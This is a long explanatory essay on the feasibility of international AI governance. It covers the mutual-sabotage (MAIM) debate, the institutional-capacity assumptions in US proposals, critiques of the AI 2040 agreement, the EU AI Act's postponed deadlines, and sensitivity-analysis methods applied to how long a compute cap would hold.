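The evidence on hidden chips and training efficiency supports Arnold's objection, at least in the long run, because satellites will reveal less as projects need fewer chips. A data centre's size also reveals little about the research inside it. But MAIM has an advantage over a treaty here, because a government could act on intelligence it would never show to an inspectorate. It could also attack on suspicion, without proving a violation.

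A government that suspects cheating might still not know when to act. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts a nuclear attack, which crosses an obvious line, with progress towards superintelligence, which may be gradual. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will know how fast their rivals are advancing and so will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticises the plan's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. If the red lines are vague, one government could believe it was staying within them while another was preparing to bomb it.

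Another objection is that sabotage might not work even against a project in plain view. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the basic threat is not credible, because neither the US nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. MIRI also doubts that sabotage could deny a rival progress. The Iranian precedent is not very encouraging for MAIM, since Iran kept enriching uranium after the cyberattacks. A delay of a year or two might still be valuable, but a state that expects only a delay may decide to build anyway.

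In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such critics by restating the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. They think the right stabilising measures would make that impulse less dangerous. This is a reasonable case for planning around sabotage, but it is an argument about motives, and a frightened government with poor information might attack a harmless data centre as readily as a dangerous one. For the threat to deter, each government also has to believe that its rival can tell whether it is complying, because otherwise holding back would not make it any safer.

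MAIM could also make projects harder to see. A government that expects an attack on its data centres has a reason to bury, disperse or hide them, just as a licensing rule gives companies a reason to hide chips. It also has a reason to protect them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that frontier projects could become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. An analyst who judges MAIM by how visible and vulnerable data centres are today therefore assumes that the policy wouldn't affect either, when it would probably change both.

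The outcome also depends on whether the modeller includes shared risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the US and China as they approach AGI, and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome until the model includes risks that both countries share. A state that fears only defeat has a reason to sabotage its rival whatever the rival does. If it also fears losing control of its own AI, it has a reason to slow down at home, even if nobody can detect cheating.

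## What do the studies assume about governments and institutions?

A government that fears losing control of AI may want to slow its own companies down but may not be able to. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, and some would resist. Most of the game-theoretic models leave this problem out because they treat each state as a single player that can do whatever it chooses. RAND's newer model is a partial exception, since its states decide how closely to oversee their AI industries.

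A body's institutional capacity consists of its legal authority, staff, expertise and procedures. A measure that has to last for years also needs durability, the ability to survive changes of government. The table applies these components to the invented licence rule.

| Component | What the licensing body needs | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Power to demand records, enter data centres and stop a training run | A company refuses an inspection, and a court agrees with the company |
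| Staff | Enough people to process applications and visit sites | Inspectors visit a few large sites and ignore the rest |
| Expertise | People who can tell whether a company's figures are plausible | The body accepts whatever companies report |
| Procedure | Criteria for granting a licence, deadlines and a way to appeal | Companies don't know how to comply |
| Durability | Funding and legal backing that outlast the current government | The next government stops enforcing the rule |

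The five components can't easily replace one another. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being in place when the rule takes effect. If those chances were independent, all five would be in place only 33% of the time. In the hypothetical detection example, any one layer could expose a covert project. Correlation makes detection less reliable, since the layers can fail together, but it makes a complete licensing body more likely. A government determined enough to pass the law may also pay for the inspectors. If the five components always came together, the licensing body would have all of them 80% of the time.

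Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public institutions agree in advance which capabilities or incidents would automatically trigger stricter controls. Officials would then not have to argue about the response during a crisis, but they would still need the expertise to recognise that a trigger had been reached. Xavier's framework synthesises earlier work and has not been tested in the paper.

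### What five American proposals take for granted

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, looked for assumptions like these in actual proposals. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, compared five:

- OpenAI's account of how it manages the risks of its most advanced models, from October 2023
- "Zero Trust AI Governance", which three civil society groups published in August 2023
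- "Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 preprint by 24 scholars
- SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024
- A framework for extreme AI risks that four US senators released in April 2024

For each proposal, the researchers asked why its authors wanted to govern AI, what they wanted to govern, who would do it and how. Comparing the answers revealed many of the assumptions. For example, a proposal that has an agency set technical standards assumes that the agency is able to set them, even if it never mentions the agency's abilities.

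| Assumption | Proposals that make it |
|---|---|
| Standards or frameworks for managing risk are necessary | 5 |
| Developers, users and government need to share information | 5 |
| Government has the talent and capacity for technical tasks such as setting standards | 4 |
| Independent auditors exist and are able to examine AI systems | 4 |
| Developers can put general guidance into practice | 4 |
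| Frameworks for reporting incidents are necessary | 3 |
| Developers can prevent the theft or leaking of models | 3 |
| Developers can shut a model down completely | 1 |

The proposals agree more about institutions than about techniques. Most of them rely on capable officials and auditors, but only two or three rely on any given method of tracing harms, labelling AI-generated content or monitoring who uses computing power. An exception is spotting risks before they cause harm, which four proposals treat as effective.

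Four of the five proposals depend on the government being able to recruit the people it needs, but their agreement doesn't make that assumption true. Narayanan and colleagues cite research on a worsening shortage of scientific and technical staff in the US, and on auditors who lack independence or work to badly defined standards. A policymaker who compared the four proposals and judged them all workable would have relied on the same assumption each time.

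The researchers suggest that a government that doesn't yet know which proposal it prefers can invest in what most of them need, such as technical staff and ways of sharing information, without committing to one. They also warn that a government that adopted several proposals could overload auditors and other people who have roles in many of them, even if each proposal on its own requires a reasonable amount of work.

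The proposals also rarely say in what order things should happen, so readers can't tell whether the writers believed the capacity already existed or expected somebody to create it. The difference matters for judging feasibility, because anyone can check whether an agency has enough engineers today, but a proposal that relies on future hiring needs a budget and a date. The 24 scholars did better than most here, since they listed some preconditions, including enough time and money for auditors to do rigorous work.

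Teams within companies can be short-lived too. OpenAI's proposal made its Superalignment team responsible for research on aligning superintelligence with human intentions, but the company disbanded the team about seven months later. Any assessment of the proposal based on the teams it named would soon have needed revising.

Five documents are too few to show how common an assumption is among AI proposals, and the researchers don't claim that the five are representative. All are American, and several are now out of date. A proposal may leave out an assumption only because its authors had nothing to say on the subject. The comparison also treats most assumptions one at a time. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that assumptions depend on each other, but they left the analysis of combinations outside their scope. For example, the view that government should oversee AI is of little use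 unless government has the resources to do it.

### The politics of AI 2040

The most detailed dispute about these assumptions concerns *AI 2040*, a plan for the US and China to delay superintelligence by ten years through a verified agreement. Dave Friedman argued in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (July 2026) that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

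His argument starts with the bargain between the two countries. Both could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. The plan gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Beijing might like for the same reason Washington would probably reject it. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. As in the repeated game, better inspections can't make an agreement work if it is worth nothing to one of the states.

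The plan assumes that Chinese leaders will change their minds as AI becomes more powerful. Friedman replies that those leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI they control to better AI they must share with foreign inspectors.

Friedman also argues that state capacity varies by task. China is good at directing companies, building infrastructure, and allocating land and power. It is much less suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The US has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise, but it can't direct companies as quickly. Congress controls spending, courts hear disputes over property, agencies have overlapping powers, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. He says the plan gives each country the other's strengths, because it has the US suddenly directing its industry as China does and China opening itself to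 auditors as the US might.

The plan uses independent evaluators to make up for the government's lack of expertise. In Friedman's view, this solves only part of the problem, because evaluators can tell an agency what a company is doing but can't give the agency public legitimacy, a procedure for settling disputes or the legal power to stop the company. He also doubts the schedule. The plan aims to put roughly 99% of the world's AI compute under inspection and goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. By his account, the project's own assessment lists some core verification work as not started or behind schedule.

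Other countries would also have to cooperate. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all help make AI chips, and each could demand something in return. The plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each side could destroy the other's. Friedman objects that it treats these countries as convenient locations.

Another critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, concentrates on how the plan would settle disputes. In the plan's story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the president telephones Xi Jinping. The two leaders shout, threaten and bargain until they agree on a ban. The reviewer points out that international agreements usually give the parties another way to settle disputes, as the World Trade Organization's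 rules are supposed to do. Without one, a government might well refuse to sign, because it would be giving a rival power over its economy without knowing what would happen in a disagreement.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if somebody proposed one. The author also thought openness about research, backed by each side's ability to destroy the other's chips, would be better than the present situation even if governments had to settle everything else case by case. That may be true once the agreement exists, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments might not sign it without knowing how they would settle disputes.

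### How likely do its authors think it is?

The plan's authors think governments are unlikely to adopt it. According to Friedman, their individual estimates of the chance range from 3% to 15%, and their analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* gives the same range for adoption and reports that the authors consider a full-speed race the most likely course, at 25% to 50%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, give 5% to 20% for "Plan A (or something like it)". The higher range may simply reflect the broader definition.

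If both of Friedman's figures are right, the chance that governments adopt the plan and it stays in good condition for ten years is between about 1.6% and 7.8%. The plan could still be worth attempting if the alternatives are worse, and even an impaired agreement might do some good. But the scenario isn't evidence that such an agreement is likely to work.

A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* compares two ways the plan could fail. It puts the chance that the deal dissolves or becomes significantly degraded before 2040 at "more like 50%", and the chance that a covert project built on diverted chips matches the best human experts undetected by then at only about 10%. On these estimates, the first failure is about five times as likely as the second, so better chip-tracking would reduce only part of the risk.

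A fragile agreement also deters cheating less, for the same reason that an agreement does when a false alarm could end it. If the risk is constant, a 48% chance of failure over ten years is about 6.3% a year. In the repeated game, with a 10% yearly chance that AGI arrives, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 17% to about 25% when this risk is added.

An agreement that ran from early 2030 to 2040 would have to survive at least two American presidential elections and five congressional ones, which is one reason to expect trouble. Friedman would prefer to begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, supported by domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. He also suggests crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. These measures would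 be easier to adopt but would do much less to delay superintelligence.

### May a recommendation assume political will?

Kokotajlo accepts that the plan is politically optimistic. He told a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". He defends the method as a way to test recommendations, arguing that many ambitious plans turn out to be unworkable when someone sets out in detail what they would require.

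The team made a similar defence in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic who had called the plan politically naive. They concede that events will never follow the plan exactly, but say the same was true of the Normandy landings, which nobody could have coordinated without a plan. They also say that a coherent scenario is difficult to write, because ideas that seemed good often conflicted with other parts of the plan and they had to choose between them.

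This is a good answer to part of Friedman's criticism. Someone can recommend a plan without predicting that it will be accepted, so the plan can reasonably assume that a president wants the agreement. But it can't reasonably assume that the government would then have the inspectors, laws and procedures to carry it out, because those are part of what the scenario is supposed to test.

The AI Futures Project partly addresses legal authority by arguing that the president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, or cut off its revenue with export controls. One commenter on the project's announcement agreed that the authority exists, and wondered why the scenario never considers a government takeover of the AI companies, which voters might find simpler and more appealing. Emergency powers would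 probably be enough to stop a training run. Ten years of inspections by a foreign rival would need money from Congress and would have to withstand lawsuits, so emergency powers are a weaker basis for them.

Friedman shows that the scenario provides little evidence about whether governments would adopt the agreement or could run it, but he doesn't show that they couldn't. His account of each country's strengths is plausible but general, and he gives no examples of similar programmes that succeeded or failed. The scenario sets out what the agreement would involve in some detail, which makes its weak points easier to find. Neither side has estimated how many inspectors the plan needs or how long it would take to train them. Such estimates would help to settle the disagreement about capacity.

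The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he may regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it may be easier to achieve and would make the deal more likely. Such regulation would also give the government some of the staff and experience that Friedman says it lacks.

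Another way to handle political will is to state that it is missing. In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues consider their proposal technically sufficient if implemented today, but note that the political will for it does not yet exist. Readers can then see that the favourable judgement covers only the technical side. People can also try to change political will, and *The current bottleneck is political will not research* criticises the approach behind Plan A and its alternatives for treating it as fixed. Under that assumption, researchers can only look for the best plan at each level of will; without it, they can also ask which actions would raise that level.

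### Europe's postponed deadlines

The European Union had the political will to pass its AI Act in 2024, and the Act gave regulators extensive legal powers. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI built into products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices, were due to follow in August 2027. The EU has since postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

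When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited missing technical standards and member states that had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for writing the standards. Companies need them because the Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, which are not specific enough to test a product against. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the law.

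Missing standards and authorities were therefore a real cause of the delay, but probably not the only one. Pressure from industry also made governments more willing to delay. Dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the Commission presented the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and make European business more competitive. The EU could have kept its original dates, since the law doesn't require companies to use the official standards, but compliance would then have been more expensive and less certain.

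A study written in 2024 could reasonably have assumed that the high-risk rules would apply from August 2026, as the law then required, and been wrong by more than a year. The EU had legal authority before it had the necessary procedures, and some member states had not decided which officials would do the work. An international inspectorate would have to do the same tasks in less time, with members that trust each other less.

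### Institutional limits in climate models

Climate researchers have gone further than AI researchers in putting institutions into their models. Many climate scenarios look for the cheapest way to meet a temperature target, as if every government could carry out the policies the model selects. *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (Bertram et al., 2024, Nature Climate Change) used several models to compare such scenarios with others that included technological, geophysical and institutional limits.

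The added limits cut the most ambitious scenarios' chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C from about 50% to between 5% and 45%, and the institutional limits had the most effect. This is strong evidence that assumptions about institutions can determine whether a target is judged feasible. Because the range is so wide, the study gives much weaker evidence of how far the chance falls.

The percentages can't be used to estimate the chances of an AI agreement, because the targets and the institutions are different. Climate modellers can also draw on decades of experience with energy and environmental policy, while AI researchers have nothing comparable. AI researchers could still copy the design by running a scenario twice, first with governments that do everything asked of them and then with limits on what governments can do.

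Suppose the world has 200 million H100e when Plan A's agreement begins. If inspectors cover 99% of them, 2 million remain outside inspection. If a shortage of staff or a dispute with a chip-owning country keeps coverage to 90%, 20 million remain outside, which is 40 times the stock in the plan's covert-project branch. Most of the 20 million would probably be doing ordinary work, but inspectors could not confirm it. Institutional problems that lower coverage by nine percentage points could therefore matter more than all the uncertainty about how many chips smugglers have moved.

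### A different Congress

Political conditions can change soon after a study comes out. The AI Futures Project published its plan in July 2026, and the US elected a new Congress that November. According to Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, far more than anyone had predicted. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against the Republicans. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

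Whether this makes AI regulation feasible depends on how many votes a measure needs. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority blocks a vote. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, four Republicans would be enough. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable, because several Republican senators have already pushed for action. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. A treaty with China would also need two-thirds of the Senate and a president willing to ratify it.

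The election therefore changed the prospects of some measures much more than others. Wiblin doubts that Congress has the votes to override a veto of rules strong enough to slow the AI race. He is more hopeful about stricter export controls, action against chip smuggling and a requirement that companies protect their models from theft. He also sees signs of very broad support for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and requiring "kill switches". Of the five proposals that Narayanan and colleagues compared, only the vetoed California bill assumed that developers could shut a model down completely. Requiring a kill switch may now be politically feasible in Washington, but a working one is no easier to build.

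Congress can also increase institutional capacity without passing a major AI law. It could put money for a federal AI regulator into a defence or spending bill, which a president finds hard to veto. Committees could make employees testify under oath about what their companies are training and which safety tests they have run, and the Senate could reject unsuitable nominees for posts that deal with AI. A later government that wanted to do more could use the staff and information gained this way.

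Wiblin wants stricter regulation, and some of his estimates of support in Congress are guesses. According to Lawfare, within about a month of Plan A's release, and before the election, Kokotajlo had changed his view of how likely policymakers were to adopt it. He was encouraged when about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably. A figure such as 3% to 15% should therefore be dated, as should an estimate of the world's chip stock.

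Wiblin expects that a sufficiently shocking AI incident could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act. He also expects that the typical legislator in the debate would then know much less about AI than the legislators who work on it now, and that the public would want a simple message such as "ban superintelligence". He advises drafting good legislation now, while there is time to think carefully.

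## How does sensitivity analysis find the assumptions that decide a conclusion?

A study of an AI agreement can depend on dozens of uncertain values, from the number of hidden chips to the number of senators who would vote for a treaty. Researching all of them would take too long, so it helps to know which ones could change the conclusion. Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's assumptions to see how much its conclusion changes. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) pairs it with uncertainty analysis. Modellers give each uncertain input a range, run the model on many samples from those ranges and see how widely the results spread. Sensitivity analysis then identifies the inputs most responsible for the spread.

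The formula for how long a cap on AI capability would hold is short enough to try the methods by hand:

T = ln(C / (H × k)) / ln g

As before, C is the compute needed to train the forbidden system today, H the number of hidden chips, k each chip's yearly output, and g the factor by which training efficiency rises each year. The table fixes C at 10²⁹ FLOP and k at 1.26 × 10²² FLOP, and gives T in years. Bold marks the combinations of H and g in which a ten-year pause holds.

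| Hidden chips | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | **16.5** | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | **10.8** | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 5.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.75 |

The lowest rate is a guess at what a pause might achieve. The rates of 3 and 6 are close to published estimates for pre-training, and 16 is the bottom of MIRI's range for catch-up progress.

### Changing one assumption at a time

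The simplest method starts from a base case, here 100,000 hidden chips and g = 3, which gives 4.0 years. The analyst then varies one input at a time, holding the others at their base values. Varying g gives answers from 1.6 to 10.8 years, a span of 9.2. Varying the number of chips gives 1.9 to 6.1 years, a span of 4.2. Training efficiency therefore looks about twice as important as the number of hidden chips.

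Changing one input at a time is easy to explain and takes few runs. A model with ten inputs, each with three possible values, needs 21 runs, while trying every combination would take 59,049.

However, the results apply only near the base case. When g is 3, cutting the number of hidden chips tenfold adds 2.1 years to the pause. The same cut adds 5.7 years when g is 1.5 but only 0.8 when g is 16, because the gain is ln 10 / ln g. The effect of one input depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction. A government that used the base case to decide how much to spend on searching for chips would expect this cut to add about two years, when it could add nearly six or less than one.

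An analyst who changes one input at a time also sees only one row and one column of the table, and so never combines g = 1.5 with a million hidden chips, where the pause lasts only 5.1 years. The analyst does see the 10.8 years that result from changing g alone to 1.5, which makes slow progress in efficiency seem to be enough for a ten-year pause.

Varying one factor at a time is still common in sensitivity analysis. Lo Piano and a co-author reviewed economic models of nutrition and public health, and found that the vast majority of those with a sensitivity analysis used this method. Lo Piano and colleagues object that these models are probably non-additive, meaning that the effect of changing several inputs together is not the sum of their separate effects.

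### Finding break-even values

A break-even value is the value of an assumption at which the conclusion reverses. To find one, the analyst fixes the result that matters and solves for the input. Setting T to ten years in the formula gives:

g = (C / (H × k))^(1/10)

A ten-year pause therefore needs g to be below about 1.95 with 10,000 hidden chips, 1.55 with 100,000, and 1.23 with a million. Readers can compare these values with whatever estimate of g they trust instead of having to accept the analyst's.

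The calculation can also give the maximum number of hidden chips. At g = 1.5, the pause lasts ten years if there are fewer than about 138,000 hidden chips. At g = 3 the limit is about 130, and at g = 6 it is less than one. No search could be that thorough, so if efficiency rises sixfold every year, better inspection can't make this cap last a decade.

Break-even values also show when a conclusion holds by only a narrow margin. The 10.8 years in the table looks like a success, but it becomes a failure if g is 1.56 instead of 1.5, and nobody can estimate g precisely enough to tell those two values apart.

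Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, ask more generally what people would need to believe to reject one option and choose another. This can help settle a dispute, because the two sides only have to agree on whether an assumption is above or below its break-even value, not on its exact value. The method gets harder to use as more inputs become uncertain. With two uncertain inputs, the break-even values form a line, and the three values of g above are points on it. With ten, they form a surface in ten dimensions, which is impossible to show in a briefing.

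### Varying everything at once

A global sensitivity analysis covers the whole range of inputs. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying everything uncertain at once, including the variables, the mathematical relationships and the boundary conditions.

The best-known global method divides up the variance of the result, which is the average squared distance from its mean. Each input gets two scores, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol. If Y is the result, Xᵢ is one input and X₋ᵢ stands for all the others, the first-order index is:

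Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the index for Xᵢ, the analyst holds Xᵢ at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for every value of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the result. It equals the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of Xᵢ.

The total index is:

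Sₜᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

To calculate the total index for Xᵢ, the analyst holds all the other inputs fixed, measures how much the result still varies as Xᵢ changes, and averages this over the possible values of the other inputs. This index includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ. If the inputs are independent, the difference between an input's two indices is the share of the variance that comes from its interactions.

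Suppose the 12 combinations in the table are equally likely. The mean holding time is 4.7 years and the variance is 19.6. Averaging each column over the three chip stocks gives 10.8, 4.0, 2.4 and 1.6 years. The variance of these four averages is 13.1, so the first-order index of g is 13.1 / 19.6, or 0.67. The row averages are 7.2, 4.7 and 2.2 years, which give a first-order index of 0.21 for the number of hidden chips. The remaining 0.12 of the variance comes from the interaction between the two. Adding this share to each first-order index gives total indices of 0.79 for g and 0.33 for the number of hidden chips.

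An input with a high first-order index deserves more research. If an input's total index is close to zero, the analyst can fix that input at one value without much effect on the result, but neither input here has a total index that low. A study that fixed the number of hidden chips at 100,000 would miss about a third of the variance, and one that fixed it at a million would miss about 85%.

A decision may depend on whether the pause is long enough rather than on how much its length varies. The difference between 1.2 and 2.4 years adds to the variance, but both are useless to somebody who wants a ten-year pause. The analyst can instead score each combination 1 if the pause lasts at least ten years and 0 if it doesn't. The first-order indices are then 0.6 for g and 0.1 for the number of chips, and the share due to their interaction rises from 0.12 to 0.3.

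### Working backwards from failure

Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method developed at RAND, is for deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are or which model to use. Lempert and colleagues say that starting from a prediction then tends to cause either gridlock, because people argue about the projections, or overconfidence in a plan that fails when the projection is wrong. RDM analysts instead start with a proposed plan, run a model of it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common.

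One example is a water agency in Southern California whose plan to 2030 left out climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases that differed in six uncertain factors. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in 120 cases. The failures came from a combination of three factors: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. The plan should cope fairly well if any one of the three is absent, so changing one factor at a time would not have revealed the danger.

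Scenario discovery finds such combinations. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described a computer-assisted version in 2010. The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows how to repeat the procedure on Bryant and Lempert's original data. The analyst labels every run as a failure or a success. An algorithm, usually the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), then looks for "boxes", ranges of a few inputs that contain mostly failures. It starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the edge, choosing slices that leave a higher proportion of failures among the remaining runs.

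Density is the share of runs in a box that are failures, and coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains. A good box is high in both, and it restricts few inputs so that people can understand it. These goals conflict because a smaller box usually has higher density but lower coverage.

In the table of holding times, ten of the 12 combinations fail to reach ten years. The box "g is at least 3" contains nine runs, all of them failures, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 90%. The box "a million hidden chips" also has a density of 100% but contains only four of the ten failures. If the analyst chooses the first box, a second is needed only to cover the remaining failure, which has a million chips and g = 1.5. A minister could understand this result without knowing any statistics. The pause fails if training efficiency at least triples every year, and with a million hidden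 chips it fails even at 1.5x.

PRIM can go wrong on real models, which have many more inputs. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists three weaknesses. PRIM doesn't fully explore the trade-offs between goals such as density and coverage, it tends to overfit by drawing boxes around chance patterns in the sample, and it may settle on a box that is better than similar ones but not the best available. The paper's remedies include running PRIM on different subsets of the inputs, which maps the trade-offs in more detail, and rejecting any box with a restriction that fails a statistical significance test.

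The analysts then change the plan and run the model again. When the water agency's plan included a review every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large, the number of failures fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra investment in recycling and water storage, which failed in 25 cases.

The same step can compare two ways of strengthening a pause. Suppose one measure finds nine-tenths of the hidden chips, and the other restricts research enough that efficiency takes twice as long to improve by any given factor. Both measures are hypothetical, and the comparison assumes they cost the same. The pause lasts ten years in three of the 12 combinations with the chip search, in four with the research limits, and in six with both.

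The search adds ln 10 / ln g years and the research limits add ln(C / (H × k)) / ln g. Both gains are divided by ln g, so the rate of progress, g, doesn't affect which is larger, even though it has by far the highest Sobol indices. The research limits add more time if there are fewer than about 794,000 hidden chips, and the search adds more if there are more chips than that. An analyst therefore has to specify the decision before asking which assumption is most important. Somebody deciding whether to rely on a ten-year pause needs to know g, but somebody who has already decided to attempt one may learn more from a better count of hidden chips.

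### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Numerical methods can vary an input only if it is on the analyst's list. Assumption-Based Planning, which RAND developed for the US Army, is a way to find assumptions missing from that list. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, call an assumption important if its failure would require significant changes to the organisation's plans. They divide implicit assumptions into those the planners haven't recognised and those they have suppressed. When they examined an Army concept for future warfare, they agreed with its developers on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of which were implicit. The planners had not recognised their assumption that the US would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons, and they had suppressed the assumption that there would still be a separate army in 15 years.

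Dewar and colleagues advise looking for statements that reflect a choice. An analyst learns little from a promise to train soldiers of the highest quality, because no army would choose to train bad ones. A decision to stress offensive operations is more useful, because the analyst can ask what conditions would make it the right choice. Another clue to an assumption is that a plan relies on something but never discusses what to do if that thing fails.

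The same questions apply to an AI treaty. Deciding to search for hidden chips only once, for example, assumes that chip tracking will work, whether or not the treaty states this.

In a later book also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. Assumptions that are both are the most likely to cause nasty surprises. In the invented licence rule, the assumption that only 1% of chips go unregistered is load-bearing because the conclusion fails if 10% do, and vulnerable because the rule gives people a reason to hide chips.

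Dewar recommends three responses to such an assumption. A signpost is an event or threshold that indicates the assumption is failing, such as a growing gap between the number of chips factories ship and the number owners register. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, for instance by registering chips at the factory. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, perhaps by training inspectors in advance to search small sites.

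Planning can also create assumptions. Dewar describes a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories in a novel way. The company now depends on the delivery of new equipment and perhaps on stable interest rates, neither of which was in its original analysis. Similarly, an agreement that relies on secure chips depends on the companies that will design them.

Outsiders often spot missing assumptions better than planners do. Dewar suggests showing them the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, because newcomers reveal some of the most critical omissions by adding something that seems obvious. It is hard to measure how many surprises this prevents, and Dewar's evidence is mostly anecdotal. In one example, the head of planning at a manufacturing company was taken aback in late 2000 to learn that its plans assumed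 the economic boom would continue. The market turned before the company had fully considered the alternatives.

Sensitivity auditing extends these questions to the whole process of building and using a model. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) gave an early account of it in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, and Lo Piano and colleagues set out its checklist of seven rules. Modellers should find the assumptions that most affect their results before critics do. An auditor's tasks include looking for assumptions, checking whether the mathematics is there to impress people, and asking whether the modellers have played down uncertainty to make a result look precise or exaggerated it to discredit a regulation.

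Lo Piano and colleagues apply the checklist to PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. The organisers publish a standard error for each country's score, but this leaves out other sources of error, such as which students took part. In some past rounds, countries exceeded the organisers' limit of excluding 5% of potential participants. A complete analysis might show only that a country ranks somewhere between fifth and twentieth.

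Another rule is to check that a calculation addresses the right question, as well as that it is correct. Lo Piano and colleagues object that PISA treats education mainly as a means to economic growth, and no change to the test's statistics would reveal this. The holding-time formula has a similar limitation because it calculates how many years a pause lasts, but not what those years are worth or who would lose by waiting.

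### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a method designed for AI policy. Someone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a government in the story keeps an agreement it would gain by breaking, the writer has made an optimistic assumption without noticing.

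The group found a problem of this kind in its own work. While drafting a scenario that appears to have become Plan A, it wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had built AI that could program better than any human. A robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist, so the writers added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

Scrutiny can also show that a policy doesn't address the main problem. The AI Futures Project considers legal liability for harm caused by AI, in a scenario where an American company uses a possibly dangerous system to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it does nothing to resolve this crisis. The group accepts that a supporter could legitimately reply that the scenario is implausible, or that liability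 is meant to solve only part of the problem. It says the method works best for plans that claim to solve the whole problem.

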